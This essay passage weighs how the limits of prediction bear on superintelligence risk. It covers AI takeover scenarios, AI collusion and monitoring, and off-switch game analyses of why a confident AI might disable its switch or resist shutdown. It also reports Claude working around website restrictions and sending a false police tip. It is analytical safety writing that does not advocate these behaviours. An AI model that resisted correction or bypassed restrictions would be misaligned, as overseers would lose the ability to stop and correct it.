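If Lorenz was right, no starting conditions should give a good forecast that far ahead. But Vonich and Hakim found their starting conditions by looking at the weather that followed, so nobody could have used the method to make a real forecast. The adjusted conditions also may not have been closer to the truth. When the researchers gave them to a second model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for GraphCast. Some of the adjustments apparently compensated for GraphCast's faults. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) argues mathematically that other models should show the same long-range skill, because the two-week limit applies only to forecasts of the atmosphere's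 full state. It acknowledges that only GraphCast had shown this skill so far.

A second study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), made the 30-day result look weaker. Adjusting GraphCast itself, with the starting conditions unchanged, cut the error over ten days by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent from adjusting the starting conditions. A better forecast therefore does not show which of the two was wrong. Vonich and Hakim then accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and a second model, Pangu-Weather. GraphCast's error reduction from those changes dropped from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21. Changes that help both models are more likely to correct real errors in the measured weather. But Vonich and Hakim are now less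 sure that the 30-day result shows a longer natural limit to prediction, since adjustments fitted to one month may only reproduce that month.

Other evidence suggests a more modest extension. When researchers started detailed physical models from nearly identical atmospheres, the simulations stayed recognizably similar for about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. So the old limit was probably somewhat too low, and a superintelligence might raise it further with better models and more sensors.

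A superintelligence could not keep extending the range of weather forecasts for long. In GraphCast, an AI weather model, small errors double about once a day until they reach their maximum size. At that rate, extending a forecast from a month to a year would require starting measurements about 10¹⁰¹ times finer, which no instrument made of atoms could supply.

### Why are lives hard to predict?

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known attempt to predict what will happen to individual people. In 2017, 160 teams competed in the Fragile Families Challenge. They had 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and ninth birthday. They had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15, such as the child's grades and whether the family had been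 evicted.

The organizers scored the predictions using R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple formula that used four facts about each family did almost as well. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

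More recently, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes and trained up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were still not very predictable, and even for the most predictable ones, this elaborate procedure was usually little better than a very simple one. But the researchers used established methods, not the latest AI, and had data on only 2,121 families, so a superintelligence might find patterns that their models missed.

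A superintelligence could also ask for better data. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), which draws on long interviews, gives three reasons why children who look identical in the data turn out differently: something may happen to one of them after the data were collected, the survey may have left out something important, or it may have recorded something important too crudely. Better questions would help with the last two but less with the first, because no survey of nine-year-olds can record that one of them will meet an inspiring teacher at 12.

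A Dutch competition shows how useful the right question can be. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, in which 147 researchers were asked to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government records of about six million people, going back to 1995, while others used a survey of 1,382 people.

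| | Government records | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new parents that the best model identified | 64% | 66% |
| Share of its predicted parents who did have a child | 55% | 91% |
| Combined score (1 is perfect) | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Estimated highest possible score | 0.88–0.96 | 0.86–0.94 |

The two columns are not quite comparable, because more of the people in the survey had children. But when the researchers tested both models on the same people, the one based on the survey still did better than the one based on twenty-five years of records on the whole country. Survey participants had been asked whether and when they intended to have children, which the records did not show, and a formula that used only their answers scored 0.64.

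The last row estimates how accurate predictions could be if chance were the only source of error. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which luck decided when couples conceived, whether pregnancies lasted and whether contraception failed. Even a model given every other fact about that population would have made mistakes. The real models fell well short of this limit, so better data or methods might improve them considerably. The limit could also rise, because the simulation treated differences in people's fertility as luck, and a medical test could detect some of them.

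This supports the main argument of *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024), that an error is irreducible only relative to the information someone has. An R² of 0.2 in 2017 is therefore weak evidence about what a superintelligence could predict. The paper also suggests that whole lives may one day be "trivial to predict", but the weakness of the evidence for a low limit doesn't show that there is no limit.

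### How good are AI forecasters?

Forecasting competitions allow a more direct comparison, because people and AIs answer the same questions about elections, prices and wars. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead. Skill seems to extend the range of a forecast much more in human affairs than in pinball.

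AI systems roughly caught up with superforecasters in 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. On questions taken from prediction markets and similar sites, the leading system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human scores dated from 2024. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute had mentioned the same weakness and planned to test people again in the autumn.

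The forecasting site Metaculus compares AIs with people forecasting at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against professional forecasters, where zero would mean that the two groups did equally well.

| Season | Bots' score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
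| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The gap in the last row is far too small to show that the professionals were really better, although four of the ten individually beat every bot. In September an AI won another Metaculus competition, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Its developer said he had spent less than 150 hours on it. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks they are close, though he compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

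None of these scores shows how close anyone is to the limit of what can be known. Two forecasters with equal scores might both be near that limit or both far below it. If an event really has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a perfect forecaster will say 70 per cent, and such an event will not happen three times in ten. Researchers might get a better idea of the limit if AI scores kept rising for some years and then stopped.

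The competitions also leave out much of what people would like to know. Questions in the Metaculus Cup cover about four months, and competent AI forecasters are too new to have been tested over several years. Progress in AI has been especially hard to foresee, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they saw only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. One such miss would prove little, since events given a 5 per cent chance should happen one time in twenty, but these forecasters have kept erring in the same direction. They usually start from how often something has happened before, which is a poor guide to events that have never happened.

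### When nobody knows the odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no reliable way to work them out. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) applies this distinction to physics. Radioactive decay counts as risk, because physicists know the exact odds. Weather is chaotic, but forecasters can still give reliable odds, so that it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when they forecast a 30 per cent chance of rain. Knightian uncertainty would remain if even the best predictor that physics allows could not give reliable odds.

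Aaronson asks whether human brains are unpredictable in this stronger sense. A machine might need to know microscopic details of a person's brain to predict what that person will do, and quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. If those details affect people's choices, even a superintelligence might be unable to give reliable odds on them. Aaronson considers this an open scientific question and is sceptical of his own theory about it.

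A more familiar kind of Knightian uncertainty comes from possibilities that nobody has thought of. A newspaper owner who listed the dangers to her business in 1990 might have given odds for a strike or a rise in the price of paper, but she probably would not have listed free websites taking her classified advertisements.

A Bayesian forecaster can reserve some probability, perhaps 20 per cent, for dangers she has not imagined. That would make her more cautious, but it would not tell her what to prepare for. A superintelligence could imagine far more possibilities, so some of what is Knightian uncertainty for people would be ordinary risk for it. It would still have trouble checking its probabilities for events with no precedent. Two superintelligences with different priors could give such an event probabilities of 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, and there would be no record of similar events to show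 which was right.

A superintelligence could not predict its own future discoveries in detail. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that nobody can predict today what they will only discover tomorrow, because a detailed prediction of a discovery already contains the discovery. A superintelligence might still foresee many human inventions by making them first.

### Predicting people who have heard the forecast

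A public forecast can change what it predicts. Suppose an AI announces every morning what share of a town's drivers will use a certain bridge, and more drivers avoid the bridge when the announced share is higher. If the AI announced zero, 80 per cent would use the bridge, and if it announced 100 per cent, only 20 per cent would. If use falls evenly between those two points, an announcement of 50 per cent brings 50 per cent, so the AI can be right by taking the drivers' reaction into account. Economists showed in 1954 that such a forecast always exists if people's response has no sudden jumps.

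If people's reaction to a forecast does have jumps, there may be no correct forecast to announce. Suppose all the drivers stay away when they hear that the bridge will be jammed, and all come when they hear that it will be clear. Either announcement makes itself false, much as Turing's program does the opposite of the halting test's result. The AI might know how the drivers would react to each announcement, but it could forecast accurately only by keeping the forecast secret.

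In other cases, either of two opposite forecasts would come true. If a trusted AI announces that a bank is about to fail, customers will withdraw their money and the bank will fail. If the AI announces that the bank is sound, customers will leave their money there and the bank will survive. Since both forecasts would be accurate, the AI can't choose between them on accuracy. It has to choose what happens to the bank, and its record as a forecaster is no evidence that it will choose well.

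Financial markets react to forecasts. If traders believe an AI's forecast that a share price will rise tomorrow, they buy the share today, and the price rises early. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the head of one forecasting company says that some customers already use its AI when making trading decisions. As more traders use such systems, each will gain less from the predictions.

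Rivals can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and the guesser wins if the choices match. Suppose the other player tosses a fair coin. If the guesser chooses heads with probability *q*, the chance of winning is

*q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½*

The answer is one half whatever *q* is, so greater intelligence cannot improve it. An AI would do better against someone who chose without a coin, because people tend to avoid long runs and fall into other patterns. But anyone can remove that advantage by flipping a coin that the AI cannot see or influence.

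Making a choice by coin toss only protects a person from having that choice guessed. If a smuggler tosses a coin to choose between two harbours, a customs service with one patrol boat will catch him half the time. With a second boat, it can cover both harbours, and the toss no longer helps him. A superintelligence running the customs service would therefore add a second boat rather than try to predict the toss.

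### Plans that do not need the details

The second boat illustrates the best reply to all these limits, which is that an intelligent agent doesn't have to predict everything because it can look for plans that work whatever happens. Heninger observes that good pinball players do this by catching the ball on the flippers, aiming it at ramps that bring it back to them, and avoiding the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

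A wedding planner cannot know whether it will rain on a date six months away. Suppose the chance is 30 per cent, rain would do $10,000 worth of damage to an outdoor party, and a marquee costs $2,000. The expected loss without a marquee is $3,000, so hiring one is the better choice. A planner who could foresee the weather perfectly would hire the marquee only when it was going to rain, at an average cost of $600. Perfect foresight is therefore worth $1,400, and it would be worth less if marquees were cheaper.

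Agents can also correct their mistakes as they go. Predicting 12 bounces in advance takes accuracy to the width of an atom. But if a player could use a magnet to nudge the ball back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its intended path after every bounce, the error would grow to only half a millimetre before the next correction, and the ball could stay among the disks indefinitely. Chaos can even make steering easier, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s, NASA engineers sent an old satellite to a comet with very little fuel by timing its manoeuvres so that the gravity of the Earth and Moon would supply most of the force needed to redirect it.

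This reply makes the knowledge claim easier to defend, because a good plan reduces how much a near-omniscient AI would have to know. But many people want a forecast for its own sake. For example, a couple may ask whether they will have a child, and a plan that prepares them for either outcome would not answer their question.

Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if the planner took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Such questions are hard to score because nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. The institute is therefore using a computer strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch the result.

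A planner can correct a mistake only if it finds the mistake in time. Rivals can also correct their own plans, and may undo the planner's. Some decisions also cannot be reversed. Suppose a government is considering releasing mosquitoes with a gene that will spread through the wild population and cannot be recalled. A superintelligence could suggest a trial on a remote island, which might reveal most of the dangers. But a five-year trial would miss any that took fifty years to appear.

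## Does the danger depend on the AI being nearly omniscient?

An AI could release modified mosquitoes without foreseeing what they will do in fifty years. But many warnings about superintelligence go beyond a single reckless act. They describe an AI that defeats everyone who tries to stop it and carries out a long plan without a serious mistake. If only a nearly omniscient AI could do that, the limits on prediction would help protect us from it.

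### Plans that chaos would ruin

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), also by Heninger and Johnson, begins with a story of this kind. An AI with no connection to the outside world says something to a person that makes them use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. Heninger and Johnson consider the story ridiculous. No intelligence could work out such a chain in advance, because somewhere along it a tiny unknown would grow until it changed what happened next. They add that few people's fears about AI depend on anything so far-fetched.

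A more common fear is that a superintelligence could manipulate anyone by simulating that person's brain and testing sentences on the simulation. AI Impacts doubts this too, because chaotic activity in neurons could make the simulation diverge from the real brain in less than a second. This is only modestly reassuring, since AI has already shifted people's opinions considerably without simulating their brains.

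In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a broader sceptical case. They accept that AI will surpass people at engineering, hacking and much of science. But they distinguish short-term goals, such as designing a bridge that engineers can test on paper, from long-term ones, such as running a company for a decade. They argue that skill at processing information helps less as the time horizon grows, until the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They conclude that an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive.

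Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. A human runs one with the help of AI engineers and advisers, and AI does everything in the other, including setting the strategy. They expect the second firm to have little or no advantage. They see a conflict between humanity and a rogue AI the same way, because people would have AI systems on their side too.

Part of their evidence comes from the tests that Swedish men took on entering the army.

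| Occupation | Average cognitive score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on this ability, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above the mean. Another explanation, from AI Impacts, is that a chief executive also needs qualities such as charisma, and firms may accept a lower score to get them. The data also compare men only with other men, so they are weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

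Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it for success, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. That part of their essay is out of date. By 2026 companies were using reinforcement learning to train agents that completed software tasks lasting hours, though such tasks are still much shorter than a strategy lasting years.

### Winning without foresight

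The appeal to chaos doesn't show that no AI could take over, because the same argument would imply that people could never have come to dominate every other large animal. People can't predict the weather a year ahead either, but they discovered regularities in the world, such as the seasons, and made other things more regular, for example by digging irrigation channels so that harvests depended less on rain. To show that a superintelligence could not go much further, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, which would also mean that human science was almost finished.

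Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rely on an advantage of this kind in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because nobody knows how to give it the right goals and nobody could stop it. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the book's online supplement, says that strong superiority in one or two respects might be enough for a decisive advantage. Its example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had the same sort of brains as the people they conquered. The example is awkward for a claim about intelligence, because the conquest of Mexico owed a great deal to local allies and to smallpox, which the Spanish neither planned nor understood. But it does show that conquerors can win without foreseeing how they will do it.

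The AI's opponents would also face whatever uncertainty remained. A casino cannot predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, but that unpredictability does not help the gamblers. On a wheel with one zero, the casino keeps on average 2.7 per cent of each bet, so a million one-dollar bets on red will bring in about $27,000, give or take $1,000.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as expecting a superintelligence to "overengineer its technology to work regardless of any lingering uncertainty". Bridge builders do the same when they make a bridge several times stronger than the heaviest expected load requires, so that it can hold an unusually heavy lorry. But a safety margin can't protect against everything, such as an employee discovering a secret plan because they happened to look at the right file.

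Whether an AI can recover from its failures may matter more than how far ahead it can predict. If a plan has 30 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, an AI that must get every step right the first time has only about a 4 per cent chance of success. If it can retry after a failure, its chance depends on how likely each failure is to expose it.

| Chance that a failure leads people to stop the AI | Chance of completing all 30 steps |
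|---|---|
| 100% | 4% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 72% |
| 1% | 97% |

The AI predicts no better in the last row than in the first. These figures are for an AI that can keep trying indefinitely and whose attempts are independent, assumptions that favour the AI. They suggest that people can greatly reduce the danger by noticing failures and acting on them, even if they cannot change how intelligent the AI is.

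Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unpredictability of AI* that nobody can consistently predict the specific actions of a system more intelligent than any person. His proof is that anyone who could predict all its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be just as intelligent. The argument does not hold for every task, since anyone can predict that a superintelligence will block a winning line in noughts and crosses. It is more convincing for difficult tasks. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would make, only that it would try to win. A human opponent of a superintelligence might likewise be fairly sure of the result without knowing any of the steps that would lead to it.

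An AI might not need to be nearly omniscient, or even more intelligent than people, to be dangerous. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs of roughly human ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and could then defeat humanity if they worked together. This scenario requires a great many computers and a reason for the AIs to cooperate.

### What the two sides disagree about

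Neither side believes that a superintelligence would know everything. Yudkowsky and Soares write of evolution that "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". On the other side, AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman go too far when they conclude that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable, and even in a chaotic system it takes skill to find and apply good rules of thumb. Heninger and Johnson conclude that chaos makes the AI's advantage smaller than one might expect, but does not bring it close to zero.

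The main dispute is over how far ahead the AI would be. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* points out that a person can match a chess program by running another copy of it and playing the moves it recommends. The important comparison is therefore between the best AI and people advised by the second-best AI. The review predicts that the first superhuman AI will be only slightly more intelligent than the cleverest people, and that rival companies will catch up within months. A rogue AI would also start with far fewer resources than governments and large firms. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, but building the bomb took a government's resources, and the politicians stayed in charge.

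Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep the other AIs on their side either, so the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. Kraus answers that preventing widespread collusion may not require AIs to be perfectly aligned with human interests. Cheap, fast models could also check the messages and records of more powerful ones for signs of a plot. It is hard to say who is right, because the answer depends on how well training works on systems that do not exist yet. The comparison with the physicists is also imperfect, since they wanted their side to win the war and could not make a million copies of themselves.

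The AI's knowledge matters most for how quickly it could act. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Understanding AI argues that living things are too complex for that and that the AI would have to do slow experiments, whose results regularly surprise even the cleverest people. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their supplement. They say a good enough reasoner can sometimes manage with the data it already has, and note that waiting for an eclipse to test general relativity didn't hold up any real scientific progress. But general relativity already explained Mercury's orbit, and existing data may be less informative about how an organism that has never existed would behave.

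An AI that had to win within a week would need to know in advance most of what it used, so the fast scenario depends on the AI being close to omniscient. If it had ten years and could work unnoticed, it could learn what it needed by experiment. The danger would then depend on people failing to notice or to act.

The book's story of a takeover makes some doubtful assumptions. It begins when an AI called Sable, which can solve the Riemann hypothesis, finishes training. Kraus objects that the company behind Sable does no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI when a plague breaks out. In reality, outsiders were checking one leading company's safety claims before a proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that misalignment in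 its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the story is not a prediction and that the future could go many other ways. This is a reasonable defence, because refuting one route does not rule out the others, but it also means the story is little evidence that any route would succeed.

### Harm from an AI that is wrong

Ignorance can make an AI dangerous too. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case that July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders.

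Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip about murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip…* (October 2026), the tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. If detectives had believed the tip, they might have questioned an innocent person. Sending it involved no long-range planning, and an AI that knew more about the murders, or about what its users wanted, would have been less likely to send it.

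Such mistakes become more dangerous as AIs gain the power to act alone. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Humble Superintelligence* (2026) observes that if one person can bring about an outcome alone, a single dissenter can do so even when 99 per cent of people think it is a bad idea. The same would be true of AIs. If 20 AIs could each release the modified mosquitoes, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to do so, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one would.

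### Would doubt make an AI safer?

Some researchers therefore want AIs to remain uncertain about what is best for humans. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. The robot can take a planned action at once, bypassing the off switch, or it can switch itself off. It can also tell the human what it plans to do and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off.

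For example, the robot may think that an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. A human who knows which it is will allow the action only if it is good. The three choices are then worth:

- *Go ahead:* 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- *Switch off:* 0
- *Let the human decide:* 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving the switch alone, because it learns something from the human's choice. If the human switches it off, the action it was considering must have been bad, and the robot does better by not taking it. If lightning pressed the switch at random half the time instead, the robot would learn nothing about the action, and waiting would have an expected value of only 1.

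Once the robot is certain that the action is good, going ahead and asking are both worth 10, so the human's decision adds no value. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, asking becomes worse than going ahead. In the next table, the human makes the wrong choice 10 per cent of the time, whether the action is good or bad.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of going ahead | Value of asking an infallible human | Value of asking a human who is wrong 10% of the time |
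|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In this example, a robot that favours the action should ask only if it estimates that it is more likely than the human to make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder assumption, in which people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, but found the same conflict between the robot's uncertainty and human error. Sometimes the robot is right not to ask. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not let the child switch it off.

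Too much doubt also makes a robot less useful. If it is more uncertain than its evidence justifies, it keeps waiting for permission it doesn't need, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the earlier result as a fine balance, in which too much certainty makes the robot unwilling to defer and too little makes it inefficient. Companies that compete to sell useful AIs might be tempted to err on the side of certainty.

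### When the AI has finished learning

Yudkowsky objects that this kind of doubt would not last. If an AI defers to people because they know something about its goal that it doesn't, it would do even better to learn what they know and then act on its own. Once it has learned all it can from people, it gains nothing more by deferring to them. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of "fully updated deference".

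Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed part of the problem. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. They wrote that if there were another source, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide. With the numbers above, asking a human who is wrong 10 per cent of the time is worth 5. A robot that could find out the truth itself would go ahead only if the action was good, which is worth 6. An AI that expected to learn the truth later would also have a reason to resist being switched off now.

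Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives a comic example. People have programmed an AI to serve their preferences, and it announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, though it isn't sure what that colour is. Such an AI might listen to anyone who corrected it about the colour, but it has no doubts about making the paperclips, which is the part that matters.

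Programmers might try to prevent this by making the AI believe that it can never fully learn what people want by watching them. But then it would also have no reason to treat someone reaching for the off switch as evidence of what they want, so it would have no reason to defer to them. It would instead pursue whatever scored best on average across the possibilities it could not tell apart. If it thought people wanted either paperclips or staples and could not find out which, it might make equal amounts of both.

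The early singularitarians wanted self-improvement to remove doubt, but in the off-switch game, a robot with no doubt has no reason to accept correction. The closer an AI came to omniscience, the less reason it would have to let people stop it. Its remaining uncertainty would give it little reason to defer to them. An AI that can't tell whether it will rain on a wedding in six months gains nothing by asking the couple, who can't tell either. It has a reason to consult people only when they know something it doesn't, such as whether they intend to have a child, and even then it can ask them and still make the decision itself.

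People need an off switch for cases in which an AI is certain and wrong. Defenders of the proposal can rightly answer that an AI which had correctly learned what people want would not need one, since switching it off when it was certain and right would be a mistake. But more evidence does not always correct an AI that started from a bad prior. Suppose a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10. An AI that is 99.9 per cent sure of actions that are in fact good only 60 per cent of the time will go ahead and gain 2 on average. It would have gained 5 by asking a human who is wrong one time in ten, but by its own estimate asking would reduce its gain by about 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct.

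A better reason for the AI to defer might not depend on its doubts about a particular action. *Humble Superintelligence* proposes building AIs that test an intervention on a small scale and seek the approval of others before acting, even when they think they know best. Schwitzgebel compares such an AI to a philosophy professor who could out-argue any student about Kant but still accepts that the student may be right. The professor can stay humble by imagining an equally expert philosopher who disagrees, and a superintelligence could imagine another superintelligence who disagrees. It might have good reason to do so, since predicting what an equally able rival will do could require carrying out all of the rival's reasoning.

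If an AI valued other people's approval for its own sake, learning more would not take that value away, and the AI would have a reason to preserve it when it redesigned itself. Its makers would still have to find a way to instil the value reliably and check that it was genuine. They would also have to accept that the AI would sometimes be right, fail to persuade anyone, and let people make a mistake it could have prevented.
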